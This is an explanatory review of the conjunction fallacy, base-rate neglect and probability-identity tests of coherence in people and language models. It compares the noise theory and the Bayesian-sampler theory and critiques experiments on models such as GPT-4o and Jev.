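Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the conjunction, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They explained it by representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda sounds much more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. (Rival theories trace the error to random noise in judgment or to small mental samples.)

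Some of these students may not have violated the conjunction rule. Next to the conjunction, "Linda is a bank teller" can seem to mean that she is a bank teller who isn't active in the feminist movement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 4% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller and a 1% chance that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Taken literally, "Linda is a bank teller" then has a probability of 5%, which is higher than the conjunction's 4%. But if the person takes it to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", its probability is only 1%, and a coherent person should choose the conjunction.

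Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out this misreading by rewording the shorter statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. Of 75 subjects, 57% still chose the conjunction. Katya Tentori and colleagues (2004) listed the "but not" case as a separate option, so that subjects didn't need to read it into the shorter statement. Most still chose the conjunction. Misreading probably explains some, but not most, of the original 85%.

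The word "probable" is ambiguous too. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people take it to mean something like "plausible", in which case the rules of probability don't apply to their answers. Tversky and Kahneman had avoided the word in one version of their experiment by asking which statement people would rather bet on, and 56% still chose the conjunction.

Asking for frequencies has a larger effect. Klaus Fiedler (1988) asked how many out of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. 22% of his subjects gave the conjunction the higher number, compared with 91% when he asked for a ranking by probability. Counting may help because it makes people picture one group inside the other. But some wordings of the frequency question still produced the error when Barbara Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments in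 2001 to settle their disagreement.

People commit the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem at rates from about 20% to about 90%, depending on the wording, so there is no single human rate to compare a language model with.

### Base-rate neglect

Another classic error is to ignore the base rate, which is how common something is before you look at the evidence in a particular case. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. If someone picked at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

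If 100,000 people are tested, the 100 who have the disease all test positive, and so do 4,995 (5%) of the 99,900 who are healthy. Only 100 of the 5,095 positive results, or about 2%, come from people with the disease.

Working with odds gives the same answer faster. Before the test, the odds of disease are 1 to 999. A positive result is 20 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one (100% against 5%), so the odds after a positive result are 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50. This factor of 20 is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it is the simplest form of Bayes' rule.

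Ward Casscells and colleagues put a question like this to 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. Nearly half answered 95%, and only 11 gave the right answer of 2%. Stating the problem in frequencies helps here too. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1996) used a version about counts of people, 76% of their subjects answered correctly.

An answer of 95% is incoherent only if the person giving it also accepts the other numbers in the problem, which conflict with it. Many vignettes give a base rate and a description of someone, but not how informative the description is. No single answer is then correct, so the tester has to change the base rate and check whether the answer changes by the right amount.

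### Conjunction tests on models before 2025

The models in the early experiments are now of historical interest. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) gave twelve classic vignettes and puzzles to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. It got six right, and all twelve answers were ones that people commonly give. In the Linda problem it chose the conjunction. But small changes to the text could make its answers much worse, which made it doubtful that the human-like answers came from human-like thinking. The vignettes are famous and were very likely in its training text, a problem that still affects such experiments.

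Gaurav Suri and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by writing new vignettes and giving them to people and GPT-3.5. Both judged a conjunction more likely than one of its parts.

By then, better models often got the original Linda problem right, which raised the suspicion that they had only learned the answer. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested this on nine models by changing details that don't affect the logic of a problem. They gave each model both versions and looked at the pairs in which it got exactly one right. If the change doesn't affect the model, it should get only the original right about as often as it gets only the changed version right.

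In one set of 400 pairs, the two problems differed in the conjunction's extra detail. In an illustrative example, Kai is a community leader with a passion for preserving his cultural heritage. One version of the conjunction says that he is a law enforcement worker who participates in cultural preservation organisations, and the other says that he is a law enforcement worker who learns to play the ukulele. In 360 pairs, GPT-4o, when asked directly, was right only on the problem with the unrelated detail, and in 5 pairs it was right only on the one with the fitting detail. It therefore committed the conjunction fallacy on at least 90% of the problems with a fitting detail, about as often as the students did on the Linda problem, though the problems were different.

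Including three solved examples in the prompt almost eliminated the error, and only one pair still had a single right answer. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step reduced the error much less (281 pairs against 3).

This experiment is weak evidence about memorisation. Representativeness predicts the same pattern in people, since a police officer who plays the ukulele sounds no more like Kai than a police officer does. In a second, more direct test, Jiang and colleagues put one solved example before each of 500 new problems. The example was either the original Linda problem or a version about a man called Bob.

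| Model | Right only after Linda | Right only after Bob | Change in accuracy from Linda to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | +0.8 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | −16.8 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | −19.4 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 | −47.0 points |
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | −53.6 points |

To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they divided the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. For GPT-4 Turbo the result is 97/√123, or about 8.7, and anything above 2 would be unusual by chance. Across the nine models, with and without an instruction to think step by step, 16 of 18 tests showed a significant drop.

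The drops in performance are real and large, and no sound reasoner would show them, but they can't be attributed to a strong bias towards the name "Linda", as Jiang and colleagues conclude. Their Bob version changes far more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, and the conjunction is listed first in his example but second in Linda's. The conjunction also came second in most of the 500 test problems, so a model that just copied the position of the right answer from the example would do well after Linda and badly after Bob, whatever their names were.

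A third experiment replaced celebrities' names with ordinary ones in 100 problems. Jiang and colleagues write that they reject every null hypothesis, but only 19 of the 54 results in their full table are significant.

### Edited puzzles and the Jev study

A good way to catch a model reciting a familiar answer is to edit the question so that the answer becomes wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this to 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles, making each one trivial with as few changes as possible. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, but showing this takes a clever proof. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because the purple and yellow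 ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. Among the reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9% and OpenAI's o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%.

To check that the models could do the easy problems, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with a new setting and the same logic, so that chameleons became football fans. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66%, so the resemblance to the famous puzzle had kept it from solving some problems it could otherwise solve. o3 rose only from 75% to 80%, about three puzzles, and on this subset it did no worse on the easy versions than on the originals (73%). Recitation seems to have been declining by 2025, at least in the best model of the set.

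These puzzles test logic in general, so they show how familiar wording can mislead a model but not how often models break the conjunction rule. Familiarity also makes more favourable results hard to interpret. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, taken from the psychological literature. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. The higher scores could reflect better reasoning or better recall of the literature.

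The largest contrast on the conjunction rule comes from Jev, a model made by TypeSafe AI. Jev takes a question with a list of options, returns a probability for each, and picks the most probable option. It doesn't write text. The company presents it as a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on the original conjunction task and an edited version between 30 September and 5 October 2026. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original and wrong in all 500 runs of the edited version.

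The edit changed the details of the question but not the correct answer, unlike the chameleon edit, which reversed the answer. Imperatrice and colleagues explain that both versions ask whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. In both, the occupation alone must be at least as probable. The paper doesn't print the new wording, so a reader can't judge whether the new version made the occupation sound like "this occupation and no activism".

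Jev gave the correct option an average probability of about 90% in the original task and between 2% and 3% in the edited version. Swapping the order of the options moved these averages by a few points at most in the edited task and about seven in the original, and never changed Jev's choice.

Five hundred runs of one prompt show that Jev's answer to that vignette is stable, but they are little evidence about its answers to others. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the subject, the plausibility of the added event, the wording, the grammatical quality and the language. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of 15,000 runs. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. It was right 40% of the time when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second, and in two scenarios changing only the order took it from never right to always right.

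A 54% error rate falls within the human range, but the comparison is rough because Imperatrice and colleagues report no human answers to the same 30 scenarios. The dependence on order is more informative, because someone who applied the conjunction rule would choose the shorter statement in either position.

Jev is built for speed, so models that reason at length may not share its failures. Of the experiments described here, only the one with edited puzzles included reasoning models, and those models date from 2024 and 2025. How today's leading models handle freshly written conjunction vignettes is an open question. Most of them may well get nearly all the vignettes right, given how much a few solved examples improved GPT-4o's answers in 2024.

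### Two ways of handling base rates

The most informative experiment on base rates, also from 2024, is in Li and Rui's *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. It started with 16 textbook problems that supply all the numbers. The five leading models of the time scored higher on average than people on every problem with a human figure. On the first problem, the models were right 95% of the time and people 18%.

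Li and Rui then removed some of the numbers. They told each model that psychologists had interviewed 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, and had written a description of each professor. The model read one description, of a man called Jason, and gave the probability that he was a computer scientist. In another version, 25 of the professors were in computer science and 75 were in the humanities.

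The test works even though nobody knows exactly how informative the description is. The prior odds that the person described is a computer scientist are 3 to 1 in the version with 75 computer scientists and 1 to 3 in the other. The description multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, so the final odds must be 9 times higher in the first version. If they aren't, the two answers are inconsistent regardless of how informative the description is.

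The human figures below come from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 study of engineers and lawyers and its replications. These used base rates of 70% and 30%, so the ratio should be about 5.4 instead of 9.

| Description | GPT-4o, high and low base rate | GPT-4o's odds ratio (should be 9) | People, high and low base rate | People's odds ratio (should be 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.75, 0.25 | 9 | 0.63, 0.43 | 2.25 |
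| Typical of the technical profession | 0.78, 0.74 | 1.25 | 0.81, 0.67 | 2.02 |
| Typical of the other profession | 0.24, 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.32, 0.19 | 1.99 |

When the description was uninformative, GPT-4o repeated the base rate, which is correct. When the description made Jason sound like a computer scientist, the model answered about 0.76 almost regardless of how many computer scientists there were. Li and Rui call the first pattern a normative mode, which follows Bayes' rule, and the second a representativeness mode, which follows similarity. The other five models were broadly alike, with ratios between 1 and 2.6 for the typical descriptions.

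On a log-odds scale, people's answers moved about 40% of the required distance for the typical descriptions and almost half of it for the uninformative one. GPT-4o's answers moved the full distance for the uninformative description and at most a tenth of it for the others. GPT-4o therefore used the base rate better than people did when the description gave no useful information, but neglected it more when the description fit a stereotype.

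Changing "indicate" to "compute" in the request for a probability led GPT-4o to work through Bayes' rule step by step, and its ratios for the typical descriptions rose to 10.0 and 8.5. The model could evidently already do the calculation, but it may not do so unless the prompt is worded like a mathematics problem.

Li and Rui's last test supplied no numbers at all. It described a graduate student, Adam, who sounded as if he belonged in agricultural and veterinary science, a small field. Asked in separate questions, GPT-4o gave on average:

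- 0.02 for a graduate student being in that field;
- 0.81 for the description, given that the student is in the field;
- 0.75 for the description, given that the student is not;
- 0.44 for Adam being in the field, given the description.

By Bayes' rule, the first three answers imply a probability of 0.02 × 0.81 / (0.02 × 0.81 + 0.98 × 0.75), which is about 0.02. GPT-4o's direct answer was twenty times higher.

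These numbers are badly incoherent, but they may not show base-rate neglect. No specific description has a 75% chance of fitting a student from outside the field, so GPT-4o was probably rating how well the description fits rather than estimating a probability. Li and Rui's data support this interpretation, because these answers track the models' similarity ratings almost perfectly. If the description is strong evidence for veterinary science, 0.44 might be reasonable, and 0.81 and 0.75 would be the wrong answers. The Jason test avoids this problem because the model never has to state how likely the description is.

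Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, also compared models' answers with the answers implied by the models' own estimates. They repeated a human study by Jack Cao and colleagues (2019) on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well behind the frontier by then. The researchers tell the model that a man and a woman work at a hospital, and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates how likely it is that the man is the doctor, then does so again after being told, for example, that the woman recently performed surgery. It also estimates what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, which lets the researchers calculate what its second answer should have been.

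Both models came close to the implied answer, as people do. The median starting probability that the man was the doctor was about 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Claude, and both models became much more confident that whoever had performed the surgery was the doctor. But in at least 99% of runs the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, whereas people mostly allowed for a few. If no nurses perform surgery, the person who operated must be the doctor, so any answer below 100% is incoherent. GPT-4o tended to answer below 100%. Claude answered 100% in all 210 runs where it had already given the 0% estimate, but its median answer was 95% when it had not yet been asked for that estimate.

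The experiment shows that the models can draw the conclusion that a strong clue supports, but it doesn't test whether they use base rates. Because the clue has a likelihood of zero for nurses, the base rate drops out of the calculation, and a model that ignored it would reach the same answer. Testing the use of base rates would have required a weaker clue.

Vitali and Banaji were more interested in how the models judge others. After a similar task about pilots, they gave each model a description of Person X, who learns that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. People gave this statement median ratings of 3 to 4 out of 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's medians were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used sex as evidence in their own answers.

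That charge looks doubtful for the accuracy ratings. If no nurse ever performs surgery, which was both models' answer in the hospital task, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. A low accuracy rating therefore follows from the models' own estimates. The charge is stronger against people, who think that some nurses do perform surgery, so the base rate should still affect their judgment.

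### What a vignette can establish

Vignettes take seconds to run, and a model's answers to the classic ones can be compared with decades of human answers. But the classic vignettes are also the most likely to appear in a model's training text, along with explanations of the trick. A right answer to the Linda problem is therefore now very weak evidence that a model respects the conjunction rule, as Jev's 500 right answers illustrate. A wrong answer is stronger evidence that it violates the rule, provided the wording has no reasonable interpretation that makes the answer correct.

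New vignettes avoid the first problem but lack human data for comparison, unless the researchers also give them to people, as Suri and colleagues did. Researchers need many vignettes as well as many runs, because a model can give the same answer to one vignette on every run, and that answer can still depend on the order of the options or the name of a hobby.

A forced choice also doesn't reveal credences. Someone who gives "bank teller" 5% and "feminist bank teller" 4% makes the same choice as someone who gives them 50% and 1%. If a model picks the conjunction, we can't tell whether it would price the two almost equally or far enough apart to lose a lot of money to a bettor. Jev's probabilities measure how strongly it favours each option as the answer to the question, so they don't fill this gap. They sum to one over the two options, but the probabilities of "bank teller" and "feminist bank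 teller" need not, because the two overlap.

A model that correctly chooses "bank teller" as more likely than "feminist bank teller" may still give incoherent probabilities, because the conjunction rule is easier to follow when both statements appear together. In separate sessions, the same model might give Linda a 3% chance of being a bank teller and an 8% chance of being a feminist bank teller.

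## Probability identities, repeated answers and two models of noisy judgment

To measure how far someone's probability estimates break the rules of probability, which a forced choice can't show, psychologists ask about each event in a separate question. They then add and subtract the answers in combinations that must equal zero if the answers are coherent.

### Sums that should be zero

The formula for the probability of "A or B", which includes the case of both, can be rearranged so that everything adds up to zero:

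P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If someone assigns probabilities of 60% to rain, 50% to wind, 40% to both and 80% to at least one, the left side is 60 + 50 − 40 − 80 = −10 percentage points instead of zero.

In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) applied this identity to 83 people's answers about the weather on a random day in Ireland. Each person judged 12 pairs of events, such as "cloudy" and "cold", on a scale from 0 to 100. In 49% of cases they gave the conjunction a higher number than one of its parts. Yet the identity averaged 0.66 points, because positive and negative errors almost exactly balanced. Its standard deviation was 27 points, so individual sets of answers were often badly incoherent.

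A second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs of events, also asked about "A and not B" and "B and not A". Six answers per pair allow eight identities:

| No. | Expression that should equal zero | Plus terms minus minus terms | Average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| 2 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 25.4 |
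| 4 | P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | 1 | 22.5 |
| 5 | P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | 1 | 26.5 |
| 6 | P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | 1 | 26.2 |
| 7 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 48.7 |
| 8 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2 × P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2 | 52.7 |

The averages are near zero when there are equal numbers of plus and minus terms, about 25 points with one extra plus term, and about twice that with two.

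Only three of the eight identities are independent, so the table contains less evidence than it seems to. Adding identities 4 and 6 cancels the P(B) terms and gives identity 7. Likewise, 5 and 6 add up to 8. The doubling therefore follows from the algebra, and would appear in any set of answers whose one-term surpluses were about equal. Two of the reported averages don't fit this algebra. Identity 2 is 6 minus 5, which gives −0.3 instead of the reported 3.8, and identity 3 is 4 plus 6 minus 5, which gives 22.2 instead of 25.4. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the pattern. It remains to explain why the surpluses in identities 4, 5 and 6 are so large and so similar.

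### Misread memories

Costello and Watts propose that people follow probability theory but make random errors in applying it. Their theory is known as probability theory plus noise. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones, but misreads each day with probability d, taking a rainy day for a dry one or the reverse. If a share p of the days were rainy, the average estimate is

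(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

The misreading biases the estimate even though rainy and dry days are equally likely to be misread. When rain is rare, there are many dry days to mistake for rainy ones and few rainy days to mistake for dry ones, so the estimate is too high on average. With d = 0.25, the average estimate is 0.30 for a true share of 0.1, 0.70 for 0.9, and 0.5 for 0.5.

Substituting this formula into the identities turns each term into (1 − 2d) times its true value, plus d. The true values cancel because the remembered days obey the rules of probability, leaving one d for every plus term, less one d for every minus term. Balanced identities therefore average zero, and those with one extra plus term average d. The students' 25 points imply that they misread about one remembered day in four. That is a high error rate, although Costello and Watts treat memory errors as just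 one possible source of noise.

The same formula predicts that when someone splits an event into n mutually exclusive parts and judges each part separately, the estimates for the parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole. On average, the estimates for the parts sum to (1 − 2d)p + nd, while the estimate for the whole is (1 − 2d)p + d. The difference is (n − 1)d, which grows with every further split.

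An event and its negation are an exception, because their average estimates sum to (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1 for any d. Someone who turns 0.1 into 0.30 also turns 0.9 into 0.70. Both estimates are far off, but on average they satisfy the complement rule, so a test that uses only claims and their negations would miss the distortion. With three outcomes, the average estimates sum to 1 + d.

### A few samples and a cautious prior

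Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same averages without assuming any misreading. In their theory, a person judges how likely an event is by recalling or imagining a small number of cases, N. If you imagine one throw at a coconut shy and it hits, the observed frequency is 100%, but one hit is not enough to conclude that you can't miss. A sensible person combines the sample with a prior, which is a view, held before seeing any cases, of which probabilities are likely.

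Zhu and colleagues use a Beta(b, b) prior, a standard curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that is symmetric around 0.5. With b = 1 it is flat. Updating this prior on S successes in N cases gives a new Beta curve with mean (S + b)/(N + 2b), as if the person had seen b extra successes and b extra failures. One imagined hit with a flat prior gives 2/3. Since S averages Np, the average estimate is

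(Np + b)/(N + 2b).

If d = b/(N + 2b), then N/(N + 2b) = 1 − 2d, and the expression becomes (1 − 2d)p + d, the formula from the noise theory. The two theories therefore predict the same averages for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, and the same values for all eight identities.

With N = 10 and b = 1, d is 1/12, or about 0.083. The average estimate for an event with probability 0.1 is then 0.167, an identity with one extra plus term averages 0.083, and the estimates for four parts of a split event sum to 0.25 more than the estimate for the whole. With a flat prior, d matches the students' surplus of 0.25 only if N is 2. Zhu and colleagues also estimated a prior from how often English texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and got b = 0.27. With that prior, the surplus is only about 0.18 even when N is 1, so the simplest version of the theory, which uses the same N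 for every question, can't explain the students' result.

The theory is attractive because the bias makes estimates more accurate. With a single sample and a flat prior, where all true probabilities are equally common, reporting the raw frequency (0 or 1) gives an average squared error of 1/6, while reporting 1/3 or 2/3 gives 1/18. The more cautious estimates are less accurate only for events with probabilities below about 0.09 or above about 0.91.

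But greater accuracy doesn't require incoherence. The estimates are incoherent on average because the person uses the same prior for every question. If the person instead added one extra case to each of the four combinations "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither", "A" would gain two of the four extra cases and "A and B" would gain one. The averages would then be coherent, provided the sample sizes were equal. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, but suggest that people use one prior for everything because it is easier, since it is often unclear whether an event is simple or a conjunction. For example, knocking down a coconut may or may not count if the coconut breaks.

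### How each theory explains the conjunction fallacy

In the original noise theory, the average estimate for "A and B" is never above the average for A. The conjunction fallacy comes from random variation around those averages. If the true probabilities are 0.05 for A and 0.04 for "A and B", and d = 0.25, the average estimates are 0.275 and 0.270. With 100 remembered cases, each estimate varies by about 0.04, so the estimate for "A and B" is higher than the estimate for A a little under half of the time.

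This account implies that the fallacy is most common when A is unlikely and B is likely and positively correlated with A, because "A and B" is then almost as probable as A. Experiments have found this pattern. This account also implies that people with noisier judgment commit the fallacy more often. Costello and Watts used the identities to estimate d for each student and found a correlation of 0.57 between students' d and their rates of conjunction fallacies.

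However, the account cannot explain rates above 50%, because chance alone can't make people rate the conjunction as more probable more than half of the time. Costello and Watts think the wording of the Linda problem inflated its 85% rate. In later work they allow more noise for conjunctions than for single events, which moves the average estimates for conjunctions further towards 0.5. If d is 0.25 for A and 0.30 for the conjunction, the averages in the example become 0.275 and 0.316, and most answers break the rule.

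The Bayesian sampler produces this result when it uses fewer samples for the conjunction. Checking whether two statements both hold in an imagined case takes longer than checking one, so a person may check fewer cases. With b = 1, ten samples for A and five for the conjunction, the average estimates are (0.5 + 1)/12 = 0.125 and (0.2 + 1)/7 ≈ 0.171. In this model, the fallacy is a side effect of relying more on the prior when there is less evidence.

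### Telling the theories apart

Since the two models predict the same averages, one way to tell them apart is by the spread of repeated answers. In the original noise theory, the person goes through a fixed memory of m cases, and only the misreadings differ between answers. The variance is therefore d(1 − d)/m, however likely the event is. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines new cases each time, and the variance is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2b)². This is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero for events that are certain or impossible, because every imagined case then has the same outcome.

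The contrast is weaker if the noise theory also involves sampling. Zhu and colleagues describe a version in which a person draws some cases from memory and then misreads a few of them. The variance in this version also peaks at a probability of 0.5, but it does not fall to zero at 0 and 1. The table compares all three models, with d = 1/12 and ten cases.

| True probability | Average answer in every version | Spread: noise, fixed memory | Spread: noise, sampled cases | Spread: Bayesian sampler |
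|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.087 | 0.118 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.132 |

(Spread is the standard deviation of repeated answers.)

The two theories predict quite different answers to questions about impossible events. The Bayesian sampler always gives 0.083, its lowest possible answer. A person with noisy memory reads all ten cases correctly with probability (11/12)¹⁰, or about 42%, and then answers exactly 0. Otherwise the person answers 0.1, 0.2 or more.

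The two theories also predict different averages for identities that involve conditional probabilities. In the noise theory, a person judging P(A given B) can misread both A and B, whereas the sampler treats conditional probabilities like any others. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two pairs of closely related descriptions of English weather, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". For four of these identities, the noise theory predicts an average of zero, while the sampler predicts positive averages for the rare pair and negative averages for the common one. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts.

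The sampler also fitted average answers better for 40 of the 59 people in this experiment and 52 of the 84 in another with less closely related events. The evidence from the spread of single answers was mixed, because the sampler fitted that spread better only when the researchers capped the number of samples at a low value. In the larger experiment, the noise theory fitted more people once the cap reached 24. So the question is still open for people, even after experiments designed to settle it.

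### Four language models in 2024

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied this method to language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They tested four models that are now far behind the frontier: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2.

The test used 24 pairs of events. Twelve were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve were mostly political or economic, such as Greece leaving the EU and Britain leaving the EU by 2025. The researchers asked the models for six probabilities per pair, as in Costello and Watts's second experiment, and told them to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. They ran every question at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, and five times at temperature 1, where it draws answers according to its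 probabilities.

All four models showed the human pattern. Deviations from zero depended on the balance of plus and minus terms, and were larger where there were more plus terms. When the models answered repeatedly, a graph of the variance of their answers against the mean looked like an upside-down U. Joakim Sundh and colleagues had found the same shape in 2023 for people, whose repeated judgments vary most when they average around 0.5 and least near 0 and 1.

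In both families, the larger model came closer to zero on the identities and varied less between repetitions, though no model was fully coherent. The larger models behaved as if they drew more samples (in the sampler's terms) or made fewer errors (in the noise theory's terms).

Zhu and Griffiths concede that these results don't distinguish the two theories. The sampler and the noise theory predict different averages only for conditional probabilities, which the six questions did not include. The upside-down U is evidence against the original noise theory, which assumes constant variance, but not against the version with sampled cases.

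Part of that shape comes from the scale. Answers between 0 and 1 that average μ can have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). Their standard deviation therefore can't exceed 0.14 if they average 0.02, but it can reach 0.5 if they average 0.5. Many different processes would produce less variation near the ends.

### Is a language model a Bayesian sampler?

Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler because language models work by predicting the next word. Under a condition called exchangeability, de Finetti's theorem lets us describe such predictions as a two-step process. The model infers the probability of each hidden process that could be producing the text, then averages the processes' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths take the hidden quantity to be the probability of the event being judged. If the model's answer accurately reflects that quantity, and the quantity's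 most probable value is close to its mean, the answer resembles the mean estimate in the Bayesian sampler.

Several of these steps are questionable. Exchangeability means that the order of the items makes no difference, which is false for words, and Zhu and Griffiths offer it only as a useful approximation at the level of meaning.

A bigger problem is that Bayesian inference doesn't by itself produce incoherence. Someone who starts with one prior over all the combinations of A and B, and updates it correctly, has coherent estimates. In the sampler theory, people's estimates are incoherent because they apply the same prior to each question separately, and the argument from next-word prediction doesn't explain why a language model would do that. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), by contrast, treats coherence as a precondition for interpreting a model's answers as Bayesian.

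Zhu and Griffiths also infer from the similarity between the four models that the pattern is inherent in autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time. But all four were autoregressive, so the study had no other type of model to compare them with.

Other processes fit the identities just as well. A model that always answers 0.5 gets 0 on balanced identities, 0.5 with one extra plus term and 1 with two. Zhu and Griffiths point this out for people, and reply that people rarely give a constant answer and that language models vary too. That disposes of the extreme case, but a milder one is more plausible. Imagine a model that says 0.5 one time in six, as a kind of shrug, and otherwise gives a coherent probability p. Its average answer is (5/6)p + 1/12, exactly the average of a Bayesian sampler with N = 10 and b = 1. There are no samples and no prior in this model, just a default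 answer. (The variance would give it away if its other answers were steady, because its answers would then vary most near 0 and 1 and not at all at 0.5.)

The models may also have learned the pattern from their training text, most of which was written by people, who tend to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. A model that learned to produce the numbers people would write could reproduce this distortion without forming judgments in anything like the way people do. I find this at least as plausible as the sampling account, and testing the identities can't show which is right.

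A model's good fit to people's probability judgments is limited evidence of how they make them. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, a later study of human estimates that uses the Bayesian sampler, claims only that the model is sufficient to reproduce its results, not that it is necessary. With language models, a good fit is even weaker evidence, because there is less independent reason to think that they imagine cases and count them.

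### Tests on newer models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment. It includes 15 event pairs modelled on those of Costello and Watts and 20 new character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One sketch describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and keeps a notebook of the birds he sees. A model then judges, for example, how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. For each item the models gave probabilities for A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", either in four separate sessions or all in one reply.

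For the character sketches, Jhang subtracted the probability of the less likely part from that of the conjunction, so coherent answers give zero or less. The difference was higher in separate sessions than in a single reply by 2.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and about 3.4 and 3.3 for two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four increases were below the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Even in separate sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one of the Gemini settings on average gave the conjunction a lower probability than its less likely part, as coherence requires.

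This result is consistent with both theories, since a stronger pull towards 0.5 in separate sessions would raise the difference. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that a model adjusts its answers when it sees the related statements together. Jhang warns that the comparison does not isolate the effect of making the rule visible, because in the single reply the model also generates all the numbers in one text.

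Other results suggest that violations of the conjunction rule have become less common. Jhang, Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's. The human figure is above the 50% limit of the original noise theory, so the theory can explain it only with its extra noise for conjunctions. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested models on 50 conjunction items and reports violation rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 10% for Mistral Large.

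A zero rate of conjunction-rule violations doesn't show that the distortion has gone. If "A and B" is much less likely than either part, a moderate pull towards 0.5 keeps the answers in the right order but still produces a surplus in the identities. With d = 1/12, true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.5 and 0.167 on average, which satisfies the conjunction rule. The same models did much worse on another *OptimismBench* test, which checks whether probabilities move in the right direction as a dose increases. They moved in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of cases. The weakest models did about as well as the strongest on this test, which may mean that some of the items are ambiguous.

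Potash points out that Zhu and Griffiths's test also pools wording noise with persistent incoherence. Using a test that separates the two, Potash finds that two of seven frontier models are coherent to within about 2 points on average. To reduce the incoherence, Zhu and Yan (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, extract probabilities from a model's internal representations of text, and find them more coherent than the numbers the model states. They test events and their negations, the one case in which both theories predict coherent averages. If a model's stated probabilities for such pairs sum to more than one on average, neither theory in its basic form can explain it.

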